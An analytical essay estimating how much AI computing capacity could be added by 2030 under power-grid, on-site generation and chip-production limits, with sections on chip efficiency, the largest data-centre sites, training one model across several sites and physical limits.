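Patel thinks the balance between the United States and China depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is fast, he expects the United States to pull ahead, because Chinese AI companies are adding computing power much more slowly than American ones. If the most important advances take until about 2035, he sees no reason why China couldn't build up its chip industry and catch up, since it would also have the electricity to run the chips it makes.

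## How much computing could be added by 2030?

A gigawatt of new chips does far more computing than a gigawatt of old ones. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, which compare chips' peak speeds at 8-bit precision, where each number takes up eight binary digits. An H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion calculations a second, and Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is rough because memory and networking also affect what a chip achieves in practice.

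### Computing per gigawatt

Epoch AI's January 2026 totals for the chips sold through 2025 are 15 million H100-equivalents and 30 GW, or half a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

That is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. The January figure of 15 million therefore seems to leave out most of the last quarter's sales, which the 30 GW includes. With 20 million, the ratio is 0.67 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

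Newer hardware does better. The GB200 figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the computing at the two named sites from its *Trends in AI*, and their power from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Each site's power is its IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and losses, which is 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for a large cloud company such as Meta.

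| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Site power | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 20 million | 30 GW | 0.67 million |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.9 GW | 0.9 million |
| 51,000 GB200 racks | 10 million | 10 GW | 1.0 million |
| xAI's Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.3 GW | 1.1 million |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.0 GW | 1.9 million |

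A 1 GW site full of GB200s could therefore do the following in a 100-day training run:

1 million × 1,979 trillion = 2 × 10²¹ calculations a second at peak

2 × 10²¹ × 30% × 8.64 million seconds = 5 × 10²⁷ calculations

The 30% is the share of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes a large training run achieves, not the share of rated power that the chips draw. At 16-bit precision the chips run half as fast, so the total falls to about 2.6 × 10²⁷.

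By Epoch AI's figures, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is ten times what xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run as of October 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat the training of GPT-4 23 times a month at 16-bit precision. A site with a million H100-equivalents could do it about 200 times in 100 days.

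### Three paths to 2030

How many gigawatts companies can add depends on what limits them. The grid column below assumes that American data centres can use only new capacity on the public grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate this at barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising past 20 GW by the end of the decade. The column rises steadily from 15 to 20 GW and gives data centres all of it, leaving none for factories, homes or cars. In PJM, a gigawatt of peak demand needs slightly less than a gigawatt of accredited capacity, including reserves, so the two can be treated as equal.

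This estimate also counts power plants that data centres build for themselves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 GW of new data centres in 2026, 6 GW more than the grid adds, so on-site power starts at 6 GW. They also expect data centres to buy more than 50 GW of generating equipment a year by 2029, enough for 40 GW of load after allowing for spares. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those two years gives 11 GW in 2027 and 21 GW in 2028. The table keeps 40 GW for 2030 because their equipment forecast stops at 2029.

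On the chip side, the limit in 2030 is EUV machines, at Patel's 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of IT power. If chipmakers have 600 machines at the start of that year, spend half the machines' time on AI, and sites need 25% more than IT power:

600 ÷ 3.5 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 107 GW

The chip column rises to that figure from 32 GW in 2026, which is roughly the middle of the range estimated from chip counts. In the earlier years, factory space and memory limit chip production more than EUV machines do.

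| Year | US grid only | US grid and on-site power | World chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 GW | 21 GW | 32 GW |
| 2027 | 16 GW | 27 GW | 43 GW |
| 2028 | 18 GW | 39 GW | 59 GW |
| 2029 | 19 GW | 59 GW | 79 GW |
| 2030 | 20 GW | 60 GW | 107 GW |
| Total | 88 GW | 206 GW | 320 GW |

The last column covers the whole world, so the comparison depends on how many of the chips go to the United States. Morgan Stanley expects the country to have 55% of the world's computing. At that share, it would receive 59 GW of chips in 2030, just under the 60 GW that the grid and on-site plants could power. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to customs records. At that share, the chips would need 77 GW, 17 GW more than the country could supply. Other data centres would also use some of the 60 GW. If developers could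 use only the grid, power would be a much tighter limit than chip supply at either share.

Announced projects are a poor check on these totals because so many never open. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of the proposed sites above 100 MW will be built, and that half of those will reach their planned power. If 25% of the planned power comes into use, 206 GW of working sites would require more than 800 GW of proposals.

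The United States uses about 500 GW of electricity on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres draw around half of their connection capacity on average over a year, so an extra 206 GW of sites would use about 103 GW, or a fifth of the country's current consumption. The grid-only path would use less than a tenth. Ostrovsky expects American AI data centres to need 100 GW in total by 2030 if the trend continues, and notes that all of American industry averaged 120 GW in 2025.

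Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* describes a scenario in which data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If that 3% is the IEA's 950 TWh, total generation would be about 32,000 TWh, an average of 3.6 TW. The chip path's 320 GW plus the 30 GW sold by 2025 would use 5% of that average at half load. The world generates plenty of electricity for this many chips, but getting it to particular sites in particular years is difficult, as PJM's customers have found.

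### What better chips add

To turn the three paths into computing, suppose that a gigawatt of new chips holds 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 40% more each year, reaching 3.8 million in 2030. The sums for each year then add up to:

| Path | Power added, 2026–30 | H100-equivalents added | Compared with the stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grid only | 88 GW | 200 million | 10 times |
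| US grid and on-site power | 206 GW | 530 million | 26 times |
| World chip production | 320 GW | 840 million | 42 times |

If chips did not improve, the totals would be 88, 206 and 320 million, so better chips more than double the total on every path.

Even on the chip path, sales grow more slowly than they have recently. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, annual sales would rise from about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, close to the 32 million on the chip path, and to 1.3 billion in 2030, when the chip path adds only about 410 million. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth is already slowing, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be temporary, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

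The 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) bases it on the best GPUs and TPUs over many years, measured at 16-bit precision. At 8 bits, a GB200 does about 2.7 times as many calculations as an H100 for 1.7 times the power, so efficiency improved by around 60% in two years, or 25% a year. At 25%, the chip path would add about 590 million H100-equivalents instead of 840 million. However, Meta's plan for Hyperion implies 1.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt by early 2028, which matches the 40% trend.

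Counting only peak calculations may also miss part of the gain. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and the links between chips, which limit how quickly a model can respond.

The biggest AI companies could keep growing for a while even if growth in the world's AI computing slows, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing grew a third faster than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips.

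### Replacing the chips in a full site

A data centre that can't get more power can still add computing by replacing its chips. A 1 GW site that installed H100s in 2023 would hold about 570,000 of them, since each needs 1.75 kW including its share of the site's other power use. If performance per watt improves by 40% a year, new chips in 2028 will deliver 5.4 times as much computing per watt. The same gigawatt could then run the equivalent of about 3.1 million H100s, a gain of 2.5 million.

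But the owner has to buy a full gigawatt of new chips. If they were Rubins, that would take Patel's 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors and 170,000 wafers of memory, exactly as many as for a new building. The owner also loses the old chips:

| What the owner does with 1 GW of new chips | Power needed | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Builds another site and keeps the H100s | 2 GW | 3.6 million |
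| Replaces the H100s | 1 GW | 3.1 million |

Replacing older chips saves power but gives up the computing they could still do. It makes much more sense when power is scarce than when chips are, which may be why so many H100s were still running in 2026.

Worldwide, replacing all 30 GW of chips sold through 2025 with 2030 models would raise their computing from 20 million to about 115 million H100-equivalents. It would take more than a quarter of the 107 GW of chips on the 2030 chip path. Many of the old chips will have worn out by then, and their replacements will come from the same production. The paths above count new chips and don't subtract any that owners retire.

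### The largest single sites

World totals don't show how much computing one company can gather in one place, which matters for training a single model. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by computing, has only 3–4% of the world's total. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most IT power in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene campus had 824 MW. Epoch AI thinks such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

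According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year). The record for computing has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). Better chips account for the difference of about 40% a year. The computing trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data within its likely errors, the estimated rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

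Known plans suggest that power will grow more slowly. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. On the ten-month trend, the largest site would reach about 3,600 MW by then. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so it could miss a few. But gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so most that will open by mid-2028 should already be visible.

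Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It forecasts 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. It describes this as a return to the trend, though extending its fitted line to January 2028 gives about 5 million. After reviewing every site that could plausibly take the record, Epoch AI concluded that growth faster than the trend was unlikely through 2028.

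An older projection has held up well so far. In April 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. It assumed that power would keep doubling every year. Working backwards at that rate gives figures to compare with real sites:

| Date | Implied by the 2025 projection | Largest site, IT power |
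|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 0.75 GW | 1.04 GW (New Carlisle) |
| Mid-2028 | 2.25 GW | 2.26 GW planned (Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| June 2030 | 9 GW | None tracked at that size |

Builders are ahead of the projection now and on course to match it in 2028. Reaching 9 GW at a single location would then take two more doublings in two years. The developer Crusoe says its Wyoming site could grow to 10 GW, and SoftBank has ordered almost 8 GW of turbines for Ohio, so a developer may attempt it. No power plant in the United States can supply 9 GW, since the largest has a capacity of about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky.

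### Training one model at several sites

The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks will have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power when complete. If one training run could use several sites at once, it could use that much power without a 9 GW campus. Companies may want to train across sites soon, because the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the largest site has grown.

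In October 2025 Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would link them. Every site would keep a full copy of the model and train it on its own share of the data. After each batch, the sites would combine their corrections and update all the copies, so the links would have to be fast enough that the chips aren't idle for long.

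The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in batches of 1.1 billion:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion = 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds per update

At 16 bits per parameter, one set of corrections is 1.15 million gigabits. A link carrying 6 million gigabits a second sends it in 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to cover the distance. The total is about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the time for an update. At worst, the run would take 105 days instead of 100. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the price of the buildings.

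Epoch AI's calculation is theoretical, and the link it describes has far more capacity than any that companies have in service. Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, quotes Microsoft's Scott Guthrie on a network between its AI data centres that carries up to 400 terabits a second, one-fifteenth of the capacity in Epoch AI's calculation. More links also mean more failures, and builders would need permits in many states. But Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case. Much of the computing for new models goes into generating training data and into reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and both are easier to split between sites.

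Companies already split training runs between data centres on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centres, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI labs now use more than one data centre for a run. Epoch AI expects labs to build single sites as large as they can power, and to link sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, Epoch AI says it doesn't expect volunteers or small firms connected over the ordinary internet to gather as much computing as the leading labs this decade.

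Linking sites works around a local power shortage, but it doesn't add any chips. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* makes this point about Europe, where utilities would rather supply several smaller sites than one giant one. Spreading a training run across those sites would help with power and let Europe pool its chips, but Europe would still have too few.

### How close are chips to the limits of physics?

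Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as Landauer's limit. An H100 running at full speed uses 700 W to do 1,979 trillion calculations a second, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, which is about 120 million times Landauer's limit.

This comparison overstates the room for improvement, since one calculation erases many bits. If an 8-bit calculation erases a thousand bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 120,000. Closing it would still take around 35 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year. Efficiency will probably stop improving long before then, because much of a chip's energy goes into moving data along wires and to and from memory, and engineers may run out of ways to reduce it. The 2030 paths stay far from Landauer's limit, since they require chips less than four times as efficient as those of 2026.

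Heat is a more immediate problem, though not for the planet as a whole. If all 350 GW on the chip path ran at full power, the heat would average 0.0007 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth and its atmosphere absorb about 240 W of sunlight per square metre. Carbon dioxide from the gas plants that power the chips affects the climate far more than this heat.

The Fairwater Wisconsin site alone would release about 2.7 GW of heat at full load. Spread over five square kilometres, that is 540 W per square metre, more than twice the average sunlight in a sunny part of the United States. Removing 1 GW of heat by evaporation would use about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially on the hottest days, when the grid has the least spare capacity.
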